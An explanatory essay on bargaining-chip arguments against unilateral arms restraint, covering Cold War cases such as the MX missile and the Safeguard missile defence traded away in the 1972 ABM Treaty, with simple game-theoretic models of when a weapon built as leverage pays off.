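# Bargaining-chip arguments against unilateral arms restraint

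## What a bargaining chip is, and the arms talks in which the argument was used

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a weapon or weapons programme that a government funds, at least officially, so that it can later give it up in return for a concession. Most of the examples come from the Cold War, when American administrations asked Congress to pay for missiles and missile defences, arguing that their negotiators needed something to trade with the Soviet Union. The idea is also an argument against unilateral restraint, which means not building a weapon, or stopping work on one, without a treaty that binds the rival to do the same. According to this argument, a state that holds back alone gives up leverage it could have traded for a concession.

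The argument is usually an appeal to a legislature. In December 1982 the House of Representatives had just voted down production money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that the administration called the Peacekeeper, and President Ronald Reagan wanted the Senate to restore the money. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1982), he told reporters he was sure that his arms negotiator, Ed Rowney, would repeat his earlier message when they met later that day: "a vote against MX production today is a vote against arms control tomorrow". He also mentioned two newspaper headlines about Soviet pleasure at the House vote.

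Reagan made the same case in March 1985, a week before new talks opened in Geneva. He said in a speech that rejecting the MX missile would "knock the legs out from under the negotiating table" (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan Lobbies Hard for MX*, 1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Negotiator Lobbies for MX* reported that later that month the administration called its negotiator Max Kampelman back from Geneva to help lobby about 150 House members before a vote on $1.5 billion for 21 more missiles. In December 1982, a veteran of earlier talks had already recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* that Congress had heard "time and again" that a vote against missile defence would undercut the American negotiator.

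### Trade, resolve and insurance

The phrase "bargaining chip" runs together three claims that have little to do with one another.

One is that the government builds the weapon, or starts to, intending to stop or scrap it if the rival makes large enough concessions in the talks.

Another argument is that building weapons shows resolve. The state need not offer to trade any particular weapon; it builds to convince its rival that it is determined and that the rival will not win a race. Reagan welcomed the Senate's March 1985 vote to fund the MX missile as "a message of American resolve" (*Statement on Senate Approval of MX Missile Production*, 1985). This argument overlaps with the broader doctrine of negotiating from strength, which claims that a rival concedes more to a state that is ahead or building up, whether or not that state offers to trade any weapon. Amy Woolf's *Bargaining With Nuclear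 Modernization* (2020) gives a recent example. In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, warned that any cut to American nuclear modernisation in the middle of a negotiation risked handing the initiative to Beijing or Moscow, but he did not offer to trade any part of the modernisation programme.

The remaining claim is that the weapon is a hedge, useful to the state if the talks fail. A hedge can be worth buying even if the rival never notices it. Officials often made this claim together with the claim about trading. In January 1970 the White House was deciding whether to expand Safeguard, a system of interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles. A staff paper that Kissinger (1970) enclosed with his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* concluded that the expansion would give the United States both a bargaining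 chip and insurance in case the talks broke down.

Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, points out that the claims about trade and resolve conflict, because a weapon cannot both prove a country's commitment and be expendable. If members of Congress are told that a missile is only there to be traded, Moscow reads the same speeches. But a president who wins the vote by calling the missile indispensable will find it awkward to trade away. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the first strategic arms talks, warned of this problem in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)* (1970). He wrote that the administration would have to take such strong positions on the threat and on the system's merits to get the Safeguard expansion through Congress that it would lose flexibility in the talks.

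Woolf calls the two views "somewhat contradictory". "Somewhat" is fair, because a government can be committed to building a weapon if there is no deal and willing to stop if there is one, just as a homeowner can be content to stay put and still sell at the right price. But both the rival and the legislature that pays for the weapon then have to believe that the government would build without a deal and stop with one.

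Present-day proposals still mix the three. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, recommends that the United States load 25 to 50 more nuclear weapons onto existing missiles, partly to signal a change of approach (resolve). Cooper also recommends that it look into building nuclear-armed hypersonic vehicles while proposing a treaty that bans or tightly limits them (trade), and prepare a larger expansion to be used only if Russia or China surges ahead (hedge). Each item needs its own defence, because evidence that rivals respond to resolve doesn't show whether Washington would give up a hypersonic weapon once it had one.

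### The weapons, and the fear of a first strike

The nuclear talks dealt mainly with "strategic" weapons, which the two superpowers could use to hit each other's homeland. These were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), kept mostly in underground silos; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and long-range bombers. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts to its target, whereas a cruise missile flies under power all the way. A sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM) is fired from a ship or submarine and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

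In 1987 the superpowers agreed to define "intermediate-range" missiles as those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres, and "shorter-range" missiles as those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The most important intermediate-range missiles were the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, and the American Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missile. They were known as the Euromissiles because they were either aimed at Europe or based there. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming ballistic missiles. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was a research programme for a far more ambitious defence. Binary chemical weapons, the one non-nuclear case in this history, keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until the munition is fired.

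The MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, shaped the arguments more than any other technology. It allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. This caused such alarm because it gave an advantage to the side that struck first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece. A country that attacks the other's silos must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains nothing by going first. If each missile carries ten warheads, ten missiles can cover all 100 enemy silos, and the attacker has 90 left. Real warheads miss and fail, so an attacker might assign two or more to each silo, but the advantage of striking first remains. Each side knows the other has this advantage too, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles on the ground.

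American officials worried most about heavy Soviet missiles, which could carry more warheads because they had greater throw-weight, the maximum load that a missile can lift onto its path. According to *American Foreign Relations*, critics of the 1972 agreements feared that the 308 heavy ICBMs left to the Soviet Union might conceivably carry forty warheads each, or more than 12,000 in all. Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at the first strategic arms talks, saw a danger even if Moscow planned no attack on American missile silos. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he feared that a president who knew the silos were vulnerable would have to back down in a crisis, and that Soviet leaders would take more risks because they expected him to.

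The Soviet Union had a similar fear, because the United States had deployed MIRVs first and was making them more accurate. In *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, Scoville (1977) wrote that accurate American MIRVs and very large Soviet missiles could each give the side that had them the means to destroy the other's weapons on the ground. According to his biographer, Nitze did not consider that Soviet leaders might be seeking an advantage for the same reasons as American leaders.

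Missile defences raised the same worry. A defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, and so make striking first more tempting. The Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967. When the American defense secretary lectured him on the dangers of ABM systems, he pounded the table and called defence moral and offence immoral. By January 1970, Smith reported to President Nixon, Soviet officials had come to accept that such defences could be destabilising because they raised doubts about retaliation.

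### The talks, 1969 to 1993

The dates and limits below for the nuclear agreements come from Woolf and American Foreign Relations. "Launchers" means missiles and bombers, however many warheads each carries.

| Negotiation | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) | 1969–72 | ABM Treaty, with two defended sites a side (one from 1974); five-year Interim Agreement capping ICBMs and SLBMs but not warheads |
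| SALT II | 1972–79 | Ceiling of 2,400 launchers a side; the United States never ratified it |
| INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) | 1981–87 | Ban on all American and Soviet land-based missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range |
| START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) | 1982–91 | Ceiling of 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 launchers a side |
| START II | 1992–93 | Ceiling of 3,500 warheads a side and no MIRVs on ICBMs; it never entered into force |
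| Chemical Weapons Convention | signed 1993 | Multilateral ban on chemical weapons |

The INF and START talks both stopped in late 1983 and resumed in March 1985. Under the 1972 treaty, each side used satellites and electronic monitoring from outside the other's borders to verify compliance. The INF Treaty added inspectors on the ground.

### Supporters, doubters and the question of restraint

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Nitze both worked to keep Safeguard alive as leverage, though they agreed on little else about the talks. Nitze lobbied Congress for the system in 1969. *America's Cold Warrior* describes leverage as Safeguard's primary purpose, whatever its official purpose, but Nitze also wanted missile defences for their own sake. He worried that if the United States signed a partial deal first, Congress might cut Safeguard's remaining funding, and the Soviet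 Union would then have no reason to give up its heavy missiles in a second round. Reagan used the bargaining-chip argument in the 1980s. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, makes the fullest case for it today.

The early doubters were insiders too. Smith accepted that the existing Safeguard programme put useful pressure on Moscow, but he questioned whether expanding it would add much more than further research would. By 1982 he and Paul Warnke, another former chief negotiator, were arguing more bluntly that a weapon the country needs for its security can be justified on its merits, without a bargaining-chip rationale. The Christian Science Monitor's contributor reported this argument with approval. It is a good test of a budget request, but it does not quite answer the supporters, who can reply that a weapon of modest military value might still win a valuable concession.

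Herbert Scoville, who had served in the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, rejected bargaining chips as a pitfall. He wanted to reverse the usual order by stopping a programme first, letting the other side reciprocate in its own way, and then negotiating a treaty to make the result permanent. He had two precedents for this. President Kennedy halted American atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, and a treaty banning such tests followed within about two months. Nixon ended the American biological warfare programme in 1969, and an international convention followed in 1972.

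These precedents show that restraint doesn't have to end a negotiation, but they are weaker than Scoville suggested. By his own account, the test ban was more an environmental measure than an arms control one, because both countries moved their tests underground and then tested more often than before. He also described a less successful case, the testing moratorium that began in 1959 and ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing on a very large scale.

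Cooper thinks that people like Scoville have the order of restraint and negotiation backwards. He criticizes a Union of Concerned Scientists proposal that Washington first renounce new tactical nuclear weapons, then withdraw those it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate a treaty with Moscow. He objects that Washington could have offered the first two steps in exchange for something, and that Russia would have no reason to bargain for limits the United States had already imposed on itself. He adds that three U.S. administrations in a row renewed old weapons without expanding the arsenal and asked for talks, while Russia and China built up their arsenals and declined to talk.

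The objection that restraint gives away a bargaining chip is strong when the rival wants the concession enough to offer something in return. The recent record is harder to interpret, because a rival may be building weapons for reasons that American restraint does not affect. Cooper himself reports China's stated position that it will join nuclear talks only once it is level with the two larger powers. If China means this, a bigger American arsenal would delay talks unless Beijing concluded that it could never catch up.

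A state that chooses not to build a weapon may lose something to trade, its rival's motive to negotiate, or its own protection if no treaty results. How much it loses depends on what "not building" means. When the Senate debated Safeguard in 1970, Woolf recounts, some members thought that funding research would give the United States enough leverage, while others held that without a commitment to deploy, it would have nothing to exchange for limits on Soviet defences. Scoville would have added that a state can reverse its own restraint more easily than it can leave a treaty, so it still has the option to build after stopping a programme.

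Officials at the time also distinguished between delaying a weapon and losing a vote on it, which the speeches to Congress did not do. A State Department paper of January 1970 judged that delaying Safeguard's second phase would not seriously weaken the American position, so long as work on the first continued, but that asking Congress for the second phase and being refused could cut the Soviet incentive to negotiate "almost to the vanishing point". Smith had the same fear. Neither was arguing that the United States could safely build nothing, but the damage they feared would come from losing a public vote, and a government that never asks for the money does not run that risk. A vote against a weapon can therefore hurt the talks even if not seeking the weapon would not have hurt them. Not seeking it would hurt the talks only if the rival believes in the programme, stands to be hurt by it and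 has no cheap way to match it, the owner prefers the deal to the weapon, and each side can check that the other complies.

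## How a weapon can change the terms a rival will accept

A bargaining chip, when it works, changes what happens if the talks fail. Each side's disagreement payoff is what it would get in that case. A side with a better disagreement payoff can demand more because it has less to lose by walking out. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed some properties that a reasonable bargain should have and proved that only one bargain has them all. When two sides are dividing a fixed total, Nash's solution gives each side its disagreement payoff and splits the rest equally.

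Suppose a treaty between two countries, A and B, is worth 10 in total, in arbitrary units that cover money saved, safety and anything else the two governments care about. If neither country has built a new weapon and the talks fail, each gets 2. The treaty therefore adds 6, and if they split that equally, each gets 5.

Now suppose A builds a weapon before the talks, at a cost of 1. Without a treaty, A would be safer than before and B in more danger, so the disagreement payoffs become 4 and 0. There is still 6 to split. Under the treaty, B gets 3 and A gets 7, or 6 after paying for the weapon. In this case, which is the strongest for the bargaining-chip argument, A gives up the weapon and is still 1 better off than if it had never built it.

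But B can make the same calculation. If B also builds, at the same cost, the two weapons offset each other and the disagreement payoffs return to 2 and 2. Each side then gets 5 from the treaty, or 4 after subtracting the cost of its weapon.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | A 5, B 5 | A 3, B 6 |
| A builds | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 3 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and each gets 4, when each would have got 5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The loss is easy to miss because the two sides still sign a treaty. Both governments can claim that their weapon brought the other side to terms, although they would have got the same terms without the weapons and saved the money.

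The example also assumes that A will part with its weapon. Suppose A grows attached to it, for reasons that are often domestic, until it values keeping the weapon at 9. B would get 2 without a treaty. The two sides now need at least 11 between them, but the treaty is worth only 10, so no division can satisfy both.

A's attachment to the weapon looks like bargaining strength until it rules out a treaty. If A valued the weapon at 7, it would get 7.5 from a treaty and leave B with 2.5. At 8 there would be no gain left to split, and above 8 there would be no treaty. An outsider watching A's demands rise would have trouble telling whether A was bargaining well or about to lose the deal.

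### Binding oneself instead of building

Nash's equal split is an idealisation. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, doubted that logic alone leads to one outcome in such a situation. In the example without weapons, any division that gives each side between 2 and 8 is better for both than no deal, and each side knows that the other would accept less than it is asking for. Schelling thought that the advantage often goes to the side that can make itself unable to concede.

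Thomas Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. A government can use a similar tactic when its legislature sets the negotiators' terms by law and will not meet again in time to change them.

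In the example, suppose A's legislature will ratify no treaty that gives A less than 6, and B knows it. B does better to accept the remaining 4 than to end up with 2. A gets the 6 it would have netted by building a weapon, without building one. But B's government may also commit itself to a minimum of 6 at the same time. Together they would then need 12 when only 10 is available, and the talks would fail although both wanted a treaty. Schelling thought the tactic always carried this risk of stalemate, and that a democracy and a dictatorship might differ in how well they could use it.

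His essay complicates the doctrine of negotiating from strength. It lists military potency, along with intelligence and money, among qualities that are "by no means universal advantages in bargaining situations". A weak government may get more than a strong one if it plainly cannot concede and the strong one plainly can. A weapon still shifts the range of possible deals if it makes failing to agree worse for the rival, but the essay shows that a government with no new weapon can also have leverage.

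### Honest chips and bluffs

A bargaining chip combines a threat to build or keep a weapon with a promise to give it up for a deal. Schelling made a similar point about coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he argued that the victim must expect the harm and be able to avoid it by giving in. Whether a government can make both the threat and the promise believable depends on what it wants.

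| What the government wants | If the talks fail | If a treaty would stop the rival too | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon, whatever the rival does | It builds | It would still rather build | No chip |
| The weapon only if the rival has it | It builds if the rival does | It stops | An honest chip |
| No weapon, whatever the rival does | It does not build | It does not build | A bluff at most |

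A government that wants a weapon only if its rival has it can negotiate honestly, because it really would build the weapon without a treaty and really would stop with one. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, suggested a way to find such weapons. He asked which technologies, available to both superpowers, Americans might wish had never come along, such as missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles. If both sides would wish the same weapon away, they have an obvious trade. But the threat to build works only against a rival that is building, or may soon build, the same kind of weapon, so it is useful for getting both sides to ban that weapon and much less useful for winning a concession on something else.

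If a government wants the weapon regardless, its rival will believe its threat to build it but not its promise to give it up. The government might still give it up for a large enough concession. In the example where A valued its weapon at 9, negotiators could widen the treaty to cover other weapons, so that it was worth 14 in total. The two sides' payoffs without a deal would still add up to 11, leaving 3 to split. Schelling thought that, in general, the more measures a package contains, the more their one-sided advantages cancel out. This is the case for linkage, which makes agreement on one weapon depend on agreement on another, though linkage also gives the two sides more to disagree about.

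A government that doesn't want the weapon can only bluff about building it. Scoville complained that the bargaining-chip argument had become the most effective justification for weapons of doubtful military value, and those are the weapons a rival has most reason to think its opponent would drop anyway. A bluff can work if the rival believes it. But Schelling observed in his 1956 essay that it is easier to prove something true than something false, and that the surest way to make a claim believable is to make it true. The surest way for a bluffing government to convince its rival is therefore to spend the money and build the weapon.

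Real governments don't fit neatly into these types. An air force may want a missile whatever Moscow does, a president may want it only if Moscow has one, and half the legislature may not want it at all. The rival then has to guess whose preference will win. Preferences also change with the analysis behind them. Schelling recalled that many people had liked large missiles a few years earlier because they expected them to be hard to destroy in their underground sites, but that by 1960 many feared the current missiles were better suited to striking first.

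### A threat, a programme and a deployed weapon

The cheapest bargaining chip is a threat to build. Suppose B fully believes that A will build if the talks fail, and B cannot respond in kind. A would then have to pay 1 to reach 4, so its disagreement payoff is 3, while B's is 0. Splitting the remaining 7 evenly gives A 6.5, which is better than the 6 it nets by building first, because it never has to pay for the weapon. Any government that could make such a threat credible should prefer it to a weapons programme.

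A rival has to believe that the weapon will be built, so governments start programmes with budgets, contractors and tests that the rival can watch. In *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, a 1974 paper from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Richard Hayes wrote that to make a new weapon a credible bargaining chip, a government has to press on with research and testing, argue in public that it needs the weapon, and show no hesitation. Each step makes the weapon harder to stop, because money has been spent, engineers and officers have staked their careers on the programme, and some of the people who heard the public case have come to believe it.

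In the example, B can only match A's weapon or come to terms, but a government that sees a dangerous weapon coming may prefer to destroy it before it is finished. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, study a government developing nuclear weapons and a rival that may attack the programme or offer inducements to end it. They also ask why such governments sometimes keep their programmes ambiguous. A bargaining chip, by contrast, has to be visible enough for the rival to want it gone.

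A country is in the strongest position to demand a concession once its weapon is in the field, because nobody doubts that the weapon exists and the rival already feels the harm it wants to remove. But by then the owner has paid the full cost and built its war plans around the weapon, and the rival has had years to copy or counter it. Giving it up also means destroying hardware in a way the rival can confirm, whereas dropping a threat to build it would have required no action. The owner tends to be least willing to trade the weapon when the rival is most convinced of the threat, so the timing of an offer can matter as much as the weapon.

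### Hayes's ratchet

Hayes also objected to combining two American policies of the early 1970s, the demand that any agreement leave the two sides with equal forces and the collecting of bargaining chips. He accepted that equal forces can be stable and that chips had sometimes produced agreements. But he argued that a government that follows both policies at once cannot get reductions and will probably get a new round of arms competition.

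Suppose sides A and B each have 1,000 missiles, and A starts building 200 more to trade away. B will not give up 200 existing missiles to get A to cancel ones that do not exist yet, because that would leave B with 800 against A's 1,000, and B also insists on equality. B can instead start building 200 new missiles of its own and offer to cancel those. If the talks succeed, both sides cancel their new missiles and still have 1,000 each. If the talks fail, or the treaty leaves these missiles out, each side has 1,200, and the next talks start from there.

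A government that wants to trade away an obsolete weapon has to defend it in public as valuable, which then makes the weapon hard to retire. Hayes thought that American B-52 bombers and the large numbers of American ground troops in Europe had both become hard to give up for this reason. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger repeatedly argued that withdrawing some of the troops unilaterally would remove the Warsaw Pact's reason to negotiate. Hayes objected that, as a result, nobody was debating whether the troops were militarily useful where they were.

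Hayes's best historical example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, usually remembered as a success for arms control. The United States gave up a huge shipbuilding programme that Congress was unlikely to fund at anything like its wartime level. Britain, short of money and afraid of a naval race, scrapped battleships and cruisers that new technology had largely made obsolete. Japan accepted a ceiling of 60 per cent of the British and American fleets, which was well above what it had. In Hayes's reading, no one gave up very much. That may be too harsh, since preventing a race is worth something even if the ships have not been built, and the British government, which feared an American challenge, presumably thought so. But the conference fits his narrower point that trading one bargaining chip for another creates no pressure to go below the existing level.

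Schelling reached a similar view in the mid-1980s, when he wrote that arms negotiations often seemed to be driving the arms race, according to Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). He blamed a fixation on numbers and on "matching enemy capabilities whether we like them or not". A side that has to match every enemy weapon will build some that it would not otherwise want.

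Hayes overstated his case when he called the combination sufficient to prevent reductions. The INF Treaty of 1987 and START I in 1991 both set equal limits and eliminated existing weapons. The ratchet operates when each side refuses to give up existing weapons and offers to trade away only new ones, but not when each side prefers equal numbers at a lower level.

### Restraint that invites restraint

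Hayes wanted the United States to take the first step. It could announce a schedule for withdrawing some of its nuclear forces or ground troops from Europe and publicly challenge the Warsaw Pact to do the same, or it could retire the B-52s without replacing them with the planned B-1. He stressed that this was not a call for unilateral disarmament, and he expected the risk to be low. He argued that the B-52s added little to strategic stability, that war in Europe had become much less likely since the early 1950s, and that long-range missiles had made the nuclear forces based there far less useful.

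In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a more systematic version of this idea, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". A government announces a series of small steps in advance and carries them out on schedule. It invites its rival to respond with steps of the rival's own choosing, but carries out its own first few steps regardless. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step puts it in serious danger, and it takes larger steps only if the rival reciprocates.

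An obvious objection is that the rival may accept the concession and give nothing in return. Cooper makes a version of this objection when he complains about giving away steps that Washington could have traded, and the table of payoffs partly supports him. If A holds back and B builds anyway, A gets 3 when it could have had 4. But if B holds back because A does, A gets 5. The table alone doesn't show which of these will happen, because it treats the two decisions as separate and final.

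Real rivals face this choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B choose every year, and each holds back until the other builds, then never holds back again. A country that builds first gets 6 instead of 5 that year, then 4 instead of 5 every year after. Building first is worthwhile only for a government that values each year's payoff at less than half of the previous year's, and few governments are that impatient. This assumes that each side can quickly see what the other is doing and respond. If B needs ten years to catch up with a secret programme, A keeps its advantage for ten years and has a much stronger temptation to build.

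Schelling's 1960 essay discussed the moratorium on nuclear tests while it still held. The superpowers had begun it without negotiating the details, signing anything or allowing inspections. He thought this was possible partly because each expected the other to resume testing if it did, and he regarded this expectation as the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, signed or not. He also called the moratorium tentative and conditional. Its end in 1961 is evidence that informal restraint can break down, but it is weaker evidence for the bargaining-chip argument, because a signed treaty also depends on each side expecting the other to respond to a violation.

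A rival's response to a first step depends largely on what it wants. A rival that wants the weapon only if its opponent has it will probably respond to restraint with restraint. A rival that wants the weapon regardless will accept the concession and give nothing in return, but it would also have refused to give up the weapon in a like-for-like trade. If the rival never wanted the weapon, restraint gives up little and gains little. Osgood's small steps are partly a low-risk way to find out which kind of rival a government faces, and they suit weapons that the government can quickly resume building if the rival does not reciprocate.

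### The five conditions

Changing the numbers in the example one at a time shows what the bargaining-chip argument needs.

1. The rival must believe in the programme. Suppose B thinks there is only some chance that A will finish the weapon. Its effect on the disagreement payoffs shrinks in proportion, and so does A's gain from the treaty, which was 2 when B was certain. Since A pays 1 for the programme either way, it comes out ahead only if B puts the chance of completion above one-half. At one in four, A nets 4.5 and would have done better not to start.

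2. The weapon must hurt the rival. Half of A's gain came from improving its own position without a treaty, and half from worsening B's. If the weapon protected A but did B no harm, the disagreement payoffs would be 4 and 2, and A would get 6 from the treaty and net 5, exactly what it had before. B would also have no reason to ask A to give the weapon up.

3. The rival must have no cheap way to match it. Facing A's weapon, B gets 3 if it does not respond. If it builds a weapon that cancels A's, it gets 5 minus the cost. B will therefore match whenever matching costs less than 2, as it does in the example. If matching cost 3, B would net only 2 by doing it and would do better to accept A's terms. A cheap countermeasure serves B as well as a copy.

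4. The owner must prefer the deal to the weapon. What A would get by keeping its weapon, added to what B would get without a treaty, has to come to less than 10. A's preference also has to last until the treaty is signed and ratified, which may be years after the legislature first voted the money.

5. Each side must be able to check that the other complies. The treaty is worth 10 only if both sides keep it, and a government that expects its rival to cheat will not pay for a promise. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that checking can itself be the obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal military secrets that the other side could exploit. Suppose inspections leave each side 3 worse off in this way. The treaty is then worth 4 in total, no more than the 2 and 2 that the sides would get without one.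 With weaker inspections they would keep their secrets but could not trust each other to comply. New discoveries can also upset the balance. Schelling noted that between two conferences on a nuclear test ban someone found reasons to think a ban would be harder to police than it had seemed the year before, and he expected such surprises in every negotiation. The problem is least severe for weapons that satellites can count from above, and worst for those that inspectors can find only by entering factories or boarding ships.

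## A chip that was traded: American missile defence and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Even some sceptics of the bargaining-chip argument grant that it succeeded once, with missile defence. A former negotiator who attacked the argument in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982 complained that supporters had called virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip, and that the United States had then deployed those weapons in quantity, except for missile defence. The United States planned a nationwide system, began building a small part of it, and in 1972 signed a treaty in which both superpowers gave up nationwide defences.

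### Johnson's offer at Glassboro

In early 1967 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, while the United States had not yet committed to building one. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), an American paper for the NATO allies, described the Soviet interceptor, Galosh, as roughly comparable to the American Spartan but less advanced. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to prevent an arms race and raised the matter with Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Cooper misdates the summit to January.

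Johnson had tried a little restraint first. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Kosygin that he had held back from authorising full development of an American system so the two governments could explore an agreement. He had asked for talks through his ambassador three months earlier, and the Soviets had seemed willing, but nothing had followed. He asked when and where his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could meet Soviet representatives.

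Kosygin would not name a date. He objected first to limiting defences while offensive weapons kept growing. According to the summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, he was willing to agree with McNamara if the talks covered "the entire complex of the arms race". McNamara replied that he meant offensive weapons too, and Johnson repeated this in the afternoon. Two days later Kosygin still complained that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences. He also said he saw no real prospect for disarmament talks while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

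Cooper writes that Moscow rejected the American proposal out of hand, but the American records show that it refused to discuss defences alone and postponed everything else. The Soviet position was also less firm than Kosygin's table-pounding suggested. A declassified record at the National Security Archive (1967) covers his talk with the British foreign secretary earlier that year. He denounced a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way", but he also called defences costly and said he understood the view that they drive the other side to build more offensive weapons. Asked about halting work on defences, he answered that the Soviet Union had not taken a final decision, according to another copy at the National Security Archive. This qualifies any claim that an American weapon changed Moscow's mind, because Moscow was not yet fully decided.

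### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Later in 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin defence of American cities against Chinese missiles. According to Woolf, he wanted to hold down costs while recognising the programme's political value. Johnson believed that support for missile defence in Congress was wide and growing, though Garthoff (1978), in *Salt I*, later thought he was mistaken. Trading Sentinel away was not the obvious motive. In June 1968 the Senate comfortably defeated two attempts to delay or cut it. According to the Office of the Historian, the superpowers were about to announce formal arms talks and a summit that August when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed the talks until November 1969.

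By then President Nixon had turned Sentinel into Safeguard. The new plan used much the same technology, but its main purpose was to protect missile silos and bomber bases against a Soviet attack. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported 14 planned sites, while Spiers (1970) counted 12 in a State Department memorandum, *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*. Cooper points out that the change made the system cheaper, which helped in Congress, and more relevant to the balance between the superpowers. Protecting silos and bases was also the third purpose the government had given for missile defence in a few years, after a nationwide shield against the Soviet Union and a thin one against China.

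### The Senate votes

Safeguard came closest to defeat on 6 August 1969. Its main opponents wanted to allow research but forbid deployment, and they feared they were about to lose. They needed Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican senator from Maine, but she opposed any money for Safeguard, even for research. So they persuaded her to offer an amendment that would have stopped all work on Safeguard but allowed research on other kinds of missile defence. Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records the result as 50–50.

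Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against the amendment, making the count 50–51. Time noted that the 50–50 tie had already defeated the amendment, which needed a majority, though Woolf describes Agnew's vote as saving the programme.

Every proposal in the table would have restricted missile defence, and every one failed.

| Date | Proposal | For–against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Spend nothing on a missile defence before July 1969 | 34–52 | Voteview, vote 469 |
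| 24 June 1968 | Remove $227.3 million for Sentinel | 12–72 | Voteview, vote 470 |
| 6 August 1969 | Stop all work on Safeguard, including research | 11–89 | Voteview, vote 53 |
| 6 August 1969 | Stop all work on Safeguard but allow research on other systems | 50–50 (50–51 with Agnew) | Voteview, vote 54 |
| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but no deployment | 49–51 | Voteview, vote 55 |
| 7 August 1969 | Allow development and some procurement but no operational missiles | 27–70 | Voteview, vote 56 |
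| 15 December 1969 | Strike almost all Safeguard money | 36–49 | Voteview, vote 211 |
| 12 August 1970 | Remove money for further work on the first two sites | 33–62 | Voteview, vote 482 |
| 12 August 1970 | Remove $322.2 million for additional sites | 47–52 | Voteview, vote 483 |
| August 1970, about a week later | Block a third and fourth site without cutting the money | 45–53 | The Press' *Nixon Wins* (1970) |

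In the public debate of 1969, supporters of Safeguard spoke mostly about the Soviet threat. A news report preserved by Papers Past shows that some opponents warned that deployment would endanger an arms control agreement with Moscow. Nitze and others already valued Safeguard as leverage, but that was not yet the main public argument for it.

A year later the talks were under way, and the administration was telling senators that it needed approval for more sites as a bargaining point. Dole (1970), in *Statement by U.S. Senator Dole*, called the system "a bargaining chip of the greatest importance". He quoted a fellow senator who deferred to the president, Ambassador Smith and the other negotiators, all of whom reportedly insisted that approval was essential, although Smith had privately doubted that expanding Safeguard would add much. While asking colleagues to fund more of the system, Dole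 also told them that, according to the latest news stories, American negotiators had offered to give up missile defence entirely if the Soviet Union did the same and limited its offensive weapons.

That had some logic, since an offer to scrap a system is worth more if the system will otherwise grow. But the bargaining rationale also saved a programme with little other support. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), notes for an American briefing on the agreements, concede that full Safeguard could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances", and that a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

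### What the treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty, signed in May 1972, let each side defend its capital and one field of land-based missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Woolf adds that it barred the two governments from defending their whole territory or providing a base for such a defence. In a briefing to Congress that June, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Kissinger said that limiting defences would prevent a competition in them and weaken the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles.

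On 3 August the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The two dissenters called it immoral because it stopped the United States from defending its people, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. Kosygin had made a similar argument in 1967.

A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Americans chose the missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota, ran the site briefly in the mid-1970s and closed it because it was not worth its cost. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow, and that system, with newer radars and interceptors, was still in service when Woolf wrote in 2020.

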